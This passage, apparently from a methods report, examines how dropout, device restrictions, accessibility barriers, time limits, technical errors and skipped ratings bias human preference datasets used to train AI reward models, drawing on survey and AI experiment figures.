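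The broadest evidence on phones is *A Meta-Analysis of Breakoff Rates in Mobile Web Surveys* by Couper and Mavletova, a chapter in *Mobile Research Methods*, edited by Toninelli, Pinter and de Pedraza (2015). Survey researchers call dropout "breakoff". The chapter combines 39 samples from 14 studies, all conducted with online panels between 2010 and 2013. Of the 34,589 people who started a survey on a mobile device, 4,209 (12%) quit. The average dropout rate across samples, which gives smaller surveys more weight than pooling does, was 6.6% (95% confidence interval 5.3% to 8.2%). Rates in individual samples ranged from under 1% to 30.9%. The analysis covers only mobile users, so it cannot be used to measure how much a phone adds to dropout.

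Market research companies reported far higher dropout rates in the same period. According to the chapter, Decipher lost an average of 41% of smartphone users and 24% of computer users, and Kinesis lost 68% to 84% of mobile users and 17% to 23% of computer users. Panel members have usually agreed to take surveys regularly, which may explain part of the difference. Annotators trying an unfamiliar task on an open marketplace have made no such commitment, so the panel average of 6.6% probably underestimates dropout in crowdwork.

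Adapting a survey to phones reduced dropout but did not eliminate it. Couper and Mavletova report an odds ratio of 0.71, which would mean 29% lower odds of quitting in adapted surveys. However, the regression coefficient printed beside it, −0.60 on a log-odds scale, converts to 0.55, or 45% lower odds. A dropout rate of 10% would fall to about 7% on the first figure and about 6% on the second. Some experiments that compared the two versions also found lower dropout with the adapted one. In one, 13% of phone users quit the ordinary survey and 5% quit the adapted version. In another, the rates were 18% and 13%. Couper and Mavletova name an experiment by McGeeney and Marlar as an exception.

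Surveys that used more grids, drop-down menus, images, sliders and progress bars lost more phone users, though the meta-analysis did not separate the effects of these features. In one of its studies, 7% of phone users quit an adapted survey with sliders, compared with 5% for a plainer version, a gap that could be due to chance. In another adapted survey, about a third of respondents could not see an image. The same failure would prevent someone from judging two AI-generated pictures.

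### Whether the phone or its owner is the cause

People choose which device to use, so phone users may differ from computer users in ways that affect dropout on any device. Suppose that hurried people quit 20% of the time and patient people 5%, whichever device they use. If 60% of phone users are hurried but only 20% of computer users are, 14% of phone users will quit, compared with 8% of computer users. Redesigning the phone page would not reduce dropout in this case, because the phone did not cause the difference.

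Décieux and Sischka (2024), in *Comparing Data Quality and Response Behavior Between Smartphone, Tablet, and Computer Devices*, tried to separate these explanations. They studied 4,888 emigrants from Germany who started a 134-question survey. Its pages adapted to small screens, for example by splitting a grid into single questions. About 70% of respondents used a computer, 22% a smartphone and 8% a tablet. Smartphone users were younger, more often women and less often highly educated than computer users.

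To make the groups comparable, Décieux and Sischka estimated how likely each person was to use each device, given their age, gender, education and whether they lived alone. They then weighted each person by one divided by the estimated probability of the device they actually used. Someone on an unusual device for their background therefore counts for more, up to 47 times as much. After weighting, the three groups had nearly the same mix of these characteristics.

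At any given point in the questionnaire, smartphone users were 2.11 times as likely to drop out as computer users. Tablet users were an estimated 1.25 times as likely, but this difference was not statistically significant. The dropout gap between smartphone and computer users widened at a question about reasons for migrating, which had eight parts and appeared as a grid on computers but as separate questions on phones. Splitting the grid presumably made each part easier to read, but there were still eight parts to answer.

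Décieux and Sischka list the dropout estimate among their weighted results, but the weighting may not fully apply to it. The estimate covers everyone who started the survey, including people for whom some of the background information needed for weighting was missing. The weights also could not account for anything outside the four background characteristics they used, such as being on a train or caring little about the topic. The study therefore makes it less likely that background alone explains the higher dropout on phones, but it does not isolate the effect of the phone itself.

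Dropout among phone users biases a preference dataset in the same way whether the phone or the person causes it, but the best remedy depends on the cause. Improving the phone page helps if the page drives people away, while a shorter task or higher pay may do more if phone users are short of time.

The phone users who stayed in the German survey skipped fewer questions than computer users and switched to other windows less often. But their answers to an open question were about 38% shorter, and they took longer on each page. In another chapter of the book edited by Toninelli and colleagues, Andreadis found that smartphone users of a site that matches voters with parties took 17% longer per question, even though its pages suited small screens. The delay was no greater for long questions or older users, so Andreadis suspects distraction rather than trouble with the display. An annotation task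 with a strict time limit or a minimum length for written justifications would therefore probably remove more phone users, including conscientious ones.

### Browsers, scripts and faulty controls

Pages can also fail on computers. *Modus Operandi of Crowd Workers* (Gadiraju, Checco and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 100 workers on CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, and analyzed the responses of the 93 who passed attention checks. About half had faced problems with submit buttons, and 20% mentioned buttons that stayed inactive or needed several clicks. Six percent had encountered text fields that would not accept typing, and 15% described pages that wrongly rejected what they entered, especially web addresses. These figures are shares of workers who had ever had each problem, not shares of tasks that failed. When a submit button fails, the researcher can lose a finished set of judgments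 that the worker intended to send.

Gadiraju and colleagues gave 129 small tasks to 90 workers in India and 95 in the United States, and recorded their browsers, devices, processor speeds and screen sizes. Most workers used Chrome or Firefox on a laptop or desktop. Some tasks had well-designed controls, and others reproduced the faults that workers had complained about. With badly designed checkboxes, accuracy fell from 88% to 63% among workers in India and from 94% to 70% among those in the United States. Workers on mobile devices took significantly longer when they had to search the web or write something.

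The experiment measured accuracy and speed rather than dropout, but it shows another way a dataset can lose a worker's judgment. If a worker ticks the wrong box because the interface is hard to use, the dataset contains an answer the worker did not mean to give. On a factual task, a quality check may then remove the worker for the designer's mistake, but on a preference task nobody may notice the error, because either answer looks legitimate.

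Workers with slow connections and old machines also lose time and money. One Indian worker told the researchers that the images, audio and video in tasks ran up Internet charges: "Sometimes the Internet fee is greater than the rewards I earn." Indian workers with lower-resolution screens tended to take longer on image tasks, and several gave up on transcribing poor-quality audio. Developers who collect preferences between AI-generated videos should expect similar problems. *Evaluating hardware differences for crowdsourcing and traditional recruiting methods* (2023) reports that some researchers handled demanding tasks by recruiting only people with powerful enough machines, while others ran the heavy computation on a server. Using a server lets people with weak computers take part, though they still need a good connection.

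Modern annotation pages rely on JavaScript, code that runs in the annotator's browser, to load responses, move sliders and save answers. Décieux and Sischka removed 40 of their 4,928 respondents (0.8%) because they had blocked JavaScript. A page that can't work without it would lose such people immediately. Researchers also often use scripts to record who leaves, as Han and colleagues did in their study of abandonment. If the recording script doesn't run, someone who saw a blank page may not be counted as a dropout, which makes the measured dropout rate too low.

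### Screen readers and other accessibility barriers

Many blind people use a screen reader, which is software that reads a page aloud and lets them move through it with a keyboard. It relies on labels in the page's code. If a designer adds a slider or thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as unlabeled graphics, the annotator may hear only "button," or nothing, and be unable to tell which response the control belongs to. A ranking task that requires dragging responses into order can be impossible with a keyboard alone. These problems follow from how the software works, and they don't show how many annotators leave because of them.

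Comparing two long responses is harder with a screen reader, even when every part of the interface is labeled correctly, because it presents one passage at a time. A sighted annotator can glance between columns, but a screen reader user has to remember the first response while listening to the second, or go back and find the relevant sentence again. Small buttons may also be hard for people with limited dexterity to use, and pale text may be hard for people with low vision to read. In the survey by Gadiraju and colleagues, nearly 15% of workers mentioned poor color contrast, although the survey did not ask whether they had a disability.

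Which annotators are lost can be closely related to the judgments a developer wants to collect. Suppose one AI response uses a table and another states the same facts in plain sentences. Many sighted annotators might prefer the table, while someone using a screen reader might prefer the sentences. If the annotation page doesn't work with a screen reader, the dataset will contain only the sighted annotators' preferences, and a reward model trained on it would learn to favor tables even for users who find them awkward. Inaccessible pages could also exclude disabled people from a values dataset about whether jokes about disability are acceptable.

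### Studies that bar phones

Some researchers avoid the problems of small screens by excluding phone users. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two computer-generated solutions to a packing problem was easier to understand. The layout closely resembles preference annotation, with two solutions side by side and four answers from "definitely left" to "definitely right." Participants needed a desktop or laptop with a webcam for gaze tracking, and had to report normal or corrected vision.

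In the main study, Pegler and colleagues approved 90 submissions, two of which were incomplete. They removed one person for using a mobile device and 14 more for failing checks within the task, leaving 73. The single device exclusion covers only the person who took part despite the rule, and leaves out everyone who saw the requirement and went elsewhere. The number who left this way cannot be worked out from the 90 submissions.

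In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also required participants to use a desktop or laptop in two experiments, where some wrote stories with an AI system that suggested continuations. In the second experiment, they screened out anyone using Safari, the browser supplied with Apple computers, because it caused errors in the interface. They also excluded people who reported serious faults, such as never receiving a suggestion or being unable to type. The final samples of 1,007 and 894 therefore represent people for whom the software worked. This is reasonable for testing the writing system, but a developer who collected preferences this way would learn nothing about the opinions of people whose browsers failed.

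Unlike people who drop out, those excluded by a ban never start, so attrition rates leave them out. A study can turn away a large part of the population and still report that everyone finished. Survey researchers call this a coverage problem. It can have a much larger effect than ordinary dropout, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 30% of potential annotators would use a phone and 70% would use a computer. If 65% of the phone users and 45% of the computer users prefer the shorter of two AI responses, then 51% of all potential annotators prefer it. The table applies two sets of dropout rates from the surveys above and then a complete ban on phones, assuming that phone users do not switch to a computer.

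| | Phone users who finish | Computer users who finish | Measured support for the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 100% | 100% | 51.0% |
| German panel's dropout rates | 91.0% | 96.7% | 50.7% |
| Decipher's dropout rates | 59% | 76% | 50.0% |
| Phones barred | 0% | 100% | 45.0% |

The German panel's dropout rates barely change the result, even though phone users drop out almost three times as often, because more than 90% of them still finish. Banning phones moves support by six points and reverses the majority. In practice, the effect would be smaller because some phone users would switch to a computer, but those who own only a phone could not.

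Banning phones may still be the right choice when they cannot display the task properly, since judgments made on an unreadable page could be worse than none. But if the developer wants to know what chatbot users in general prefer, and many of them read its answers on phones, the ban excludes annotators who see the answers as those users do. A page that shows one response at a time, with a button to switch between them, might keep many of these annotators. The developer would need to test whether the new layout changes which response people choose.

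## Time limits and technical errors

Even when the page displays properly, an annotator can run out of time or wait for an AI response that never arrives. Up to four time limits can apply to a feedback task at once. The platform limits how long the whole task may take, and the website or chat service ends idle sessions. Both of these limits mostly remove slow annotators. The researcher may also set a minimum reading time, which removes fast annotators. Finally, the software may stop waiting for a slow AI model, which usually doesn't remove the annotator but does remove one of the answers they would have judged.

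### Limits on the annotator

Workers on Mechanical Turk usually went unpaid for tasks that timed out. Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021), in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, measured the time lost this way. For a week, a browser extension recorded the activity of 100 workers as they completed 40,903 tasks of all kinds. They spent a third of their time on unpaid activities, such as searching for work. Of these activities, working on tasks that then timed out took the most time, a median of 4.5 minutes a day.

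This figure measures time rather than tasks, so it does not show what share of judgments the timeouts removed. Some workers may also have given up and let the time run out, which looks the same in the platform's records. Still, Toxtli and colleagues designed the extension to underestimate unpaid work, and it counted time only when a worker was actively using the page. Timeouts therefore discarded real work, some of it probably from people who meant to finish.

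A small difference in speed can produce a large difference in timeouts. Suppose a task has a one-hour limit, a typical annotator needs 30 minutes, and about two thirds of annotators need between 20 and 45. If completion times follow a log-normal distribution, a common pattern in which a few people take much longer than the rest, about 4% of annotators time out. Among annotators who work 17% more slowly, as smartphone users did on one voting-advice site, about 9% time out, even though the typical person in this group still finishes well within the hour.

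Whether a time limit biases a preference dataset depends on why people are slow. Someone who checks the claims in both responses takes longer than someone who judges by style. If checking makes people more likely to choose the accurate response over the fluent one, a tight limit will make the fluent response look more popular than it is.

A session can expire long before the platform's limit. Websites often recognize a visitor through a temporary code that stops working after a period of inactivity. An annotator who reads two long reports for 25 minutes without clicking anything may press "submit" and land on a login page, with the answers gone. Voice chats allow much less time. In a spoken experiment in *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), the system ended a call after 60 seconds of silence and ended any call that reached 12 minutes. The silence limit can remove a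 participant who is thinking hard as well as one whose microphone is muted.

A minimum reading time, unlike a time limit, can exclude fast workers. Han and colleagues set a 20-second minimum for most documents, which is enough time to read 80 words at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. A worker who read quickly, or who saw at once that a document was off topic, could judge every document correctly and still fail the check. An inattentive worker could pass by leaving each page open.

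Fixed minimum times also become harder to meet as people get used to a task. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, timed participants in a text chat with an AI model. The median participant took about 30 seconds to read a message, and people read faster as the conversation went on, even after the researchers adjusted for message length. A minimum based on the first message would therefore flag more people later in the task, including careful readers. In preference annotation, it would also tend to remove easy choices, because an annotator who strongly prefers one response can often decide quickly.

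### Slow AI responses

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) put a time limit on the models in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants wrote an opening prompt and rated responses from up to four models. If a model failed or took more than 30 seconds, the software dropped it and the participant rated the others. The interface waited for complete responses because some models could not display text as they generated it. The researchers had asked the models to write no more than 50 words, so 30 seconds should have been enough for a service that was working normally.

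Dropping a stuck model kept annotators from leaving, but losing one of four responses halved the number of possible comparisons, from six pairs to three. The top-rated model from the opening turn continued the conversation, so a model that the software dropped from that turn could not be judged in later turns either.

PRISM's published totals suggest that about 2.8% of expected responses went missing. The dataset has 8,011 conversations with 27,172 turns in total. If every opening turn had produced four responses and every later turn two, participants would have rated 70,366. Kirk and colleagues report 68,371, which is 1,995 fewer. If all the missing responses came from opening turns, they would make up 6.2% of the responses due there, and at most a quarter of conversations would have started with an incomplete set. These totals do not separate slow responses from other failures, or show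 whether some models failed more than others.

The distribution of failures across models and prompts matters because a model may be slowest on the prompts where it does best. Suppose a developer compares model M with a rival on equal numbers of simple and demanding prompts. If every response finished, annotators would prefer M on 40% of the simple prompts and 70% of the demanding ones, or 55% overall. But M takes longer on demanding prompts and finishes within the time limit on only 40% of them, compared with 95% of the simple ones. The rival therefore wins overall, because annotators prefer M in only 48.9% of the comparisons that take place.

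The majority reverses in this example even though no annotator leaves and each rates everything on the screen. The bias formula still applies if p is the chance that a response arrives in time, instead of the chance that a person stays. A slow model may deserve to lose because users dislike waiting, but dropping a late response records no judgment of it, not even that it was too slow.

### From 1,082 participants to 616

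Losses are much larger when a study needs people to have a working microphone and speak with a live AI model. Frantzi and colleagues recruited people in the UK and asked whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most participants then discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to support one side or the other, or given no position. A control group recorded their views without talking to a model. Everyone answered the question again at the end. The experiment measured changes of opinion rather than preferences between AI responses, but many feedback projects use a similar combination of recruitment platform, survey software and AI service.

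| Stage | Lost | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the study on Prolific | | 1,082 |
| Never entered the survey | 192 | 890 |
| Did not reach the first attention check | 17 | 873 |
| Failed the first attention check | 3 | 870 |
| Did not complete the study | 186 | 684 |
| Returned their submission on Prolific | 41 | 643 |
| Timed out on Prolific | 1 | 642 |
| Failed the second attention check | 9 | 633 |
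| Gave the AI model no response | 14 | 619 |
| Had no saved transcript | 2 | 617 |
| Had a very short, incoherent conversation | 1 | 616 |

The reported attrition rate is 29.2%, counting from the 870 people who passed the first attention check. The loss is 43% when counted from acceptance on Prolific. Of the 186 people who did not complete the study, 168 left before giving their final opinion.

Frantzi and colleagues conclude that the attrition was most likely due to technical difficulties and largely random with respect to the study's content. Their evidence includes conversation logs for the 254 people lost after the first check. Of these, 107 never opened the voice application, 92 opened it but had no conversation, and 55 talked for an average of 3.2 minutes.

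The logs fit this explanation, but also others. Someone who never opens a voice application may have a broken microphone or may not want to discuss feminism aloud with a machine. The 107 may also include people in the control group, who had no conversation to start. The 55 who did talk had time to hear the model's position before they stopped.

Far fewer cases have a specific technical cause. The model failed to connect for 14 people, four others had audio trouble, and two transcripts were missing, for a total of 20. In another 15 cases, either the silence limit or the participant ended the call, and the published summary does not separate the two. Even if all 15 were technical failures, the total would be only 35 of the 254 people, or 14%. Technical failures probably caused some of the remaining losses too, but the evidence does not show that they caused most.

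The researchers also tested whether attrition differed among the four conditions and obtained a p-value of 0.064, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They took this as a sign that dropout was unrelated to condition. If the four true rates were equal, differences at least this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. The test statistic implies that the rates in the four conditions typically differed from the overall 29% by about four points, as they would if, for example, two conditions lost 25% of their participants and two lost 33%. Such a gap could matter in an experiment on persuasion, and the test gives only weak grounds for ruling it out.

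Participants stated their opinion of feminism before the conversation, so the researchers could test their conclusion more directly by comparing the starting opinions of those who left and those who stayed. This check is also worthwhile because 49% of the people they analyzed supported Labour, compared with 34.5% of voters in the 2024 general election, even though the researchers used quotas to match the UK on political affiliation. Recruitment, attrition or both could have produced this gap.

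### What 65 lost participants can show

Kim and colleagues identified technical losses more precisely. In their experiment, American Democrats and Republicans each described a position on a political issue, which an AI model summarized. Each participant then chatted with a model that represented one of the two parties and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The researchers lost 50 people because the summary failed and 15 because of errors during the chat. They excluded only two for not completing the survey.

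Most of the 65 participants had probably done everything the researchers asked. The software retried failed requests and, if the problem persisted, let people finish the survey anyway. The researchers later excluded these participants' data by hand because of the technical failures.

The researchers compared the 65 people they lost with the 1,983 they kept, looking at age, gender, ethnicity, race, education, ideology and trust in AI. They found no statistically significant differences and concluded that the failures were random. The largest gap was in education, where 49% of the lost group and 59% of the retained group had finished college (p = 0.13).

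A group of 65 is too small to support a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the education gap runs from about 22 percentage points fewer graduates in the lost group to 2 points more. The true gap would have to be about 18 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The errors could therefore have struck people at random or fallen much more heavily on people without degrees.

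A better reason to trust the experiment is that the errors removed only 3% of its participants. Even if the lost group really had 10 percentage points fewer graduates, removing it would have raised the share of graduates in the final sample by only about 0.3 points. The losses are also too small to plausibly explain the main findings. The researchers measured how much warmer people felt toward their own party than toward the other, on scales from 0 to 100. This gap averaged 47.5 points at the start. It ended 5.3 points lower among people who talked with an agreeing model from the other party than among those who talked with an agreeing model from their own. No condition lost more than 4.3% of its participants, so losses in one condition could create the whole difference only if the people lost differed from those who stayed by more than 100 points on average.

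Kim and colleagues also found that failure rates, which ranged from 2.0% to 4.3%, did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.145). But 50 of the 65 failures happened while the model was writing the summary, before the researchers had assigned the participant to a condition, so the condition could not have caused them. Any tendency for some kinds of conversation to fail more often than others would appear only in the other 15 failures, which were chat errors. Combining these with the 50 earlier failures makes such a tendency harder to detect, and even on their own, 15 cases would reveal only a very strong one.

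### When the same error has different effects

An error that occurs equally often in every condition can still cause unequal losses. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied whether an AI model could weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory. In its second experiment, 929 people had a full dialogue with a model that disputed their belief, read a single message disputing it, or had a dialogue about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. Twenty-six people left before giving a final rating. Eight of them had never received an AI message because the first request to the model failed.

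The researchers give attrition rates with and without the people whose first request failed. The second set leaves out all of these people, even those who stayed, so subtracting its counts from the first set's shows how many of them left and how many stayed.

| Condition | Began | First request failed | Left after that failure | Left without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 354 | 5 | 5 | 13 of 349 (3.7%) |
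| Single message | 367 | 4 | 0 | 3 of 363 (0.8%) |
| Unrelated dialogue | 208 | 3 | 3 | 2 of 205 (1.0%) |

The failure looks random, since it affected between 1.1% and 1.4% of people in every condition, but its effect on the data differed by condition. All eight affected people in the two dialogue conditions left, presumably because they had no message to answer. All four in the single-message condition stayed and gave a final rating, so the analysis may count them as having read an argument they never received. Four people out of 364 could barely change the result.

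Technical failure also does not explain most of the attrition. Among people whose first request did not fail, dropout still differed significantly by condition (p = 0.011) and was highest in the full dialogue. Conversation length is unlikely to be the only reason, because the unrelated dialogue also had several turns. Some people may have left because they disliked hearing their belief challenged, in which case their departure was related to what the experiment measured. However, only two people left the unrelated dialogue, so chance could account for the difference between the two dialogues.

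Costello and colleagues tested how much this dropout mattered by assuming that none of the 26 people who left had changed their minds. The estimated effect of the full dialogue fell only from 13.2 to 12.5 points on a 100-point scale, so the main finding held. But the 2.8% attrition rate covers only people who had passed every earlier filter. The researchers had already excluded 483 of the 2,082 people who entered the study for using mobile devices, on which the chat did not display reliably, and another 136 never reached an experimental condition.

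In their first experiment, an AI model checked whether each participant had described a conspiracy theory. For about the first 20 hours, this check failed in two of the conditions, both of which used modified versions of the procedure. The researchers later classified most of the affected records and excluded the 47 that remained unclassified. Conditions often run on slightly different code, so a bug in one version affects conditions unequally.

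### How errors depend on people and topics

Technical errors can be more likely for some people than for others, even when they are outside anyone's control. The resulting data loss is therefore not necessarily random, although researchers often treat it as random because nobody chose it.

People who talk more have more chances to run into an error. If each AI response has an independent chance f of failing, the chance of at least one failure in n responses is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, that chance is 1% for one response, 3.9% for four, and 15% for 16, which is about the average number of turns in the voice study. If any error ends the conversation, the dataset will lose a much larger share of long conversations than of short ones, along with the judgments of the people who have them.

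Long messages take longer to process, so they are more likely to exceed a time limit. In the polarization experiment, the software sent the model the whole conversation at every turn, and both the participants and the model wrote more when the model represented the opposing party. If errors became more common as messages grew longer, they would be more common in those conditions, even though the same software ran all four conditions.

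Language can have a similar effect. AI models generate text in pieces called tokens, and many languages need more tokens than English to express the same thing. An answer in one of these languages can take longer to produce and miss a cutoff that the English version would meet. In a voice task, speech recognition can also fail. The system that Frantzi and colleagues used required a minimum confidence in its transcriptions and did not filter out background noise. A person with an unfamiliar accent, or with children playing in the next room, could speak normally and still appear silent.

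A weak internet connection can interrupt a response even when the AI service is working correctly. Connection quality varies with region and income, so these errors can remove more judgments from rural or poorer annotators. The losses could also bias comparisons between a short answer and one full of images, which takes more data to load.

Even random errors can bias a dataset, because some people are more willing than others to try again. The polarization survey, for example, asked participants whose summary failed to try again in a few minutes. Suppose an error hits 10% of annotators at random, and trying again always works. If 90% of those with strong opinions try again but only half of those with weak opinions do, the dataset loses 1% of the first group and 5% of the second.

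When very few judgments are missing, the gaps have little effect on overall averages. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) asked people to judge how masculine or feminine an AI model seemed after each of five three-minute text chats. The 1,060 people they kept produced 5,264 usable chats out of a possible 5,300. Even if all 36 missing ratings had been extreme, the average would hardly have moved.

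Technical errors can remove a small share of a dataset but a large share of its comparisons on one topic. Some AI services block sensitive requests before the model answers and return an error, which leaves annotators no response to rate. If the model itself refuses in words, annotators can still rate the refusal as sensible or overcautious. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 comparisons in a dataset concern self-harm, and a filter blocks 300 of them. The dataset loses only 3% of its comparisons overall, but 60% of those about self-harm. The remaining 200 probably contain the mildest requests, so a reward model trained on them would learn little about how people want an AI system to respond to the most serious ones.

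## Skipped comparisons and unrated conversations

An annotator who receives both responses may still not choose between them. On a paid task, they may press a skip button or follow an instruction to skip certain comparisons. In a chatbot, most users ignore the rating buttons. In both cases, the person continues the task or conversation, but the dataset is missing that judgment.

### What skips, ties and forced choices leave in the data

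Suppose 100 annotators compare responses X and Y. Thirty prefer X, 20 prefer Y and 50 have no view. What happens to those 50 depends on the design of the page.

| Design | Choose X | Choose Y | Choose neither | Measured support for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip button, with skips discarded | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% |
| Tie option, with each tie counted as half a vote | 30 | 20 | 50 | 55% |
| Forced choice, undecided people pick at random | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% |
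| Forced choice, undecided people pick the left-hand response, X | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

The differences matter because a reward model usually scores each response and converts the gap between two scores into a probability: P(X preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)). Support of 55% corresponds to a gap of 0.20, and support of 60% to a gap of 0.41, so discarding the undecided annotators roughly doubles the advantage the model learns for X. A developer who collects ties and then drops them before training gets the same result. Randomly swapping the positions of the two responses would bring the last row back to 55%, but would not help if undecided annotators picked the longer response.

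A developer may also tell annotators to skip comparisons that are too long or outside their knowledge. Which comparisons go unrated then depends on the subject and length of the responses. If every annotator skips legal contracts, the dataset has no judgments on contracts that an analyst could give more weight, and a reward model has to extrapolate from other material.

### Harder items lose more labels

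Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) report detailed figures on skipping from a task that did not involve AI responses. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, they hired ten workers on the freelancing platform Upwork to sort 3,000 complaints about financial products into six categories. Workers could enter 0 if they were unsure, and did so for an average of 7.9% of complaints. One complaint was about a car lender that kept phoning the borrower's workplace. Three workers filed it under debt collection, three under vehicle loans and one under student loans, and the other three entered 0.

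Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, later analyzed 2,999 of these complaints, leaving out one with no text. Individual workers skipped between about 3% and 25% of the time. The researchers measured difficulty by the uncertainty of a classifier's predictions on complaints held back from its training. Workers skipped 2.8% of the time on the easiest tenth of complaints and 17.3% on the hardest tenth, about six times as often.

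When ten people label every item, skipping only slightly reduces the share of labels that go to hard items, and the hardest tenth still receives about 9% of them. The effect is larger in a preference dataset with one judgment per comparison, because each skip removes the whole comparison. At the same rates, such a dataset would lose 17% of its hardest comparisons and 3% of its easiest. If the developer kept only comparisons that three annotators had all answered, and they skipped independently, the losses would be 43% and 8%. Since people often disagree about hard items, the remaining data would overstate how much people agree.

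Skipping also gives decisive annotators more influence. At these response rates, the most decisive annotator supplies about 29% more labels than the most cautious one. If a skipped item is offered to another annotator, the label will probably come from someone less inclined to admit doubt.

People don't always skip the items they are likely to get wrong. When Totakura and colleagues had workers sort movie plots by genre, the workers matched the reference label 56.5% of the time and skipped 3.0% of plots. On the complaints, they matched the reference label more often, 78.6% of the time, but also skipped more. Some people may also have skipped to save effort, since entering 0 was the quickest way past a long complaint. The complaint job paid 4 cents an item, including items marked 0, but only if the worker finished all 3,000, which took an estimated 20 to 25 hours.

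Totakura and colleagues discarded skipped items when they trained their models. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan show that a skip can carry information, because skips on items where two categories overlap help locate the boundary between them. In their model, this information is proportional to r(1 − r), where r is the probability of an answer, so it disappears when everyone answers or nobody does. After 600 requests for labels, a method that learned from skips had an error rate only about 0.1 percentage points lower than one that merely allowed for the risk of getting no label.

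Their model assumes that, given a complaint's text, skipping does not depend on the complaint's true category. This assumption is harder to defend for opinions. If two annotators read the same joke about religion, the one who finds it offensive may be the one who skips it.

### Why forcing an answer can be worse

Without a skip button, raters answer comparisons they would have skipped, but some of those answers will not reflect real opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Converse, who asked people about policy issues more than once. On many issues, many people's answers had almost no correlation with their earlier ones. If such people are asked to choose between two AI responses, their choices may be close to random.

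Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, express this as a formula. They studied ChatGPT's comparison mode, which occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Users have no incentive to choose carefully. Let p be the share of people who would prefer answer A on a careful reading, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. The chance that the user picks A is then:

1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

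Careless clicks pull the result toward 50%. If 60% of clicks favor A, careful users may be split 60 to 40, or everyone might prefer A on a careful reading but only 20% of clicks are careful (η = 0.2). The totals alone don't show which explanation is right. Cai and Li propose filtering out inattentive users by checking how often they prefer the stronger of two models, though such filters can also remove people with unusual tastes.

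Requiring people to answer every item can also lead to careless answers, like those of the participants in Joe and Leif's scarcity experiment who seem to have typed anything to get paid. Other people will quit because they cannot skip one item, and the dataset then loses that judgment and all their later ones.

The argument for skips is weaker when people have a slight preference. In the example of 100 annotators, suppose that of the 50 who would skip, 15 lean toward X and 35 toward Y. A forced choice would then show 55% support for Y, while a page with a skip button would show 60% support for X among the other 50. A developer can record slight preferences without forcing a choice by offering "slightly better" options, a tie and a separate "can't judge" button.

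### How often users rate AI products

Paid annotators rarely skip a rating, but users of AI products usually do. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, counted ratings by 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, counted ratings of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. People rate more often when asked. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) describes a chatbot competition that asked users for a score after each conversation. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports a trial in which 11 participants gave feedback on each analysis they completed.

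| Setting | Form of rating | Share rated |
|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant | Optional thumbs | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| BlenderBot 3 | Optional thumbs | About 4% of messages, 19% of conversations |
| Chatbot competition | Score from 1 to 5, requested at the end | Under 50% of conversations |
| Genomics trial | Feedback on each completed analysis | 96 submissions for 111 conversations |

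Feedback rates differ widely between the two products with optional thumbs, so neither rate can be used to estimate another company's. Effort also affects how much feedback people give. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), participants gave significantly more feedback through an interface built to make it easier than through ChatGPT.

Only 31% of BlenderBot 3's users ever gave a rating, and conversations with any ratings had two or three on average. Thousands of ratings can therefore represent far fewer independent opinions. *Handling Missing Responses Under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem together with missing ratings.

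### Which conversations get a rating

Xu and colleagues provided a rare check on unrated messages by paying crowdworkers to judge samples of both rated and unrated messages from BlenderBot 3. The crowdworkers called 82.5% of the unrated messages good, compared with 89.7% of the messages users had liked and 38% to 71% of those they had disliked, depending on the user's complaint. Weighted by the number of messages in each category, the figure for all rated messages is about 68%, roughly 14 points lower than for unrated ones. Only about half of the users' own ratings were positive, so a developer who relied on them would have greatly underestimated the chatbot's quality.

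Users rated about 5% of messages in ordinary conversations, but only 3% in conversations where a safety filter had flagged many messages. Ratings were therefore scarcer where people were testing or abusing the chatbot.

The balance of praise and complaint depends on how people can respond. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of BlenderBot 3 were split almost evenly, but feedback typed into a chat is mostly negative. An automated analysis of the Google developers' messages classed about 7% as negative and 1% as positive, probably because users have to reply to correct a wrong answer but not to accept a good one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that positive comments were rare and that negative ones were frequent in later turns. Written feedback also overrepresents long conversations. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), conversations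 with written feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 for all conversations, partly because nobody can comment before the first answer.

A button that records only enthusiasm has the opposite problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on "Love" reactions. Over ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave the reaction, but the researchers warn that using it alone would put too much weight on positive tone.

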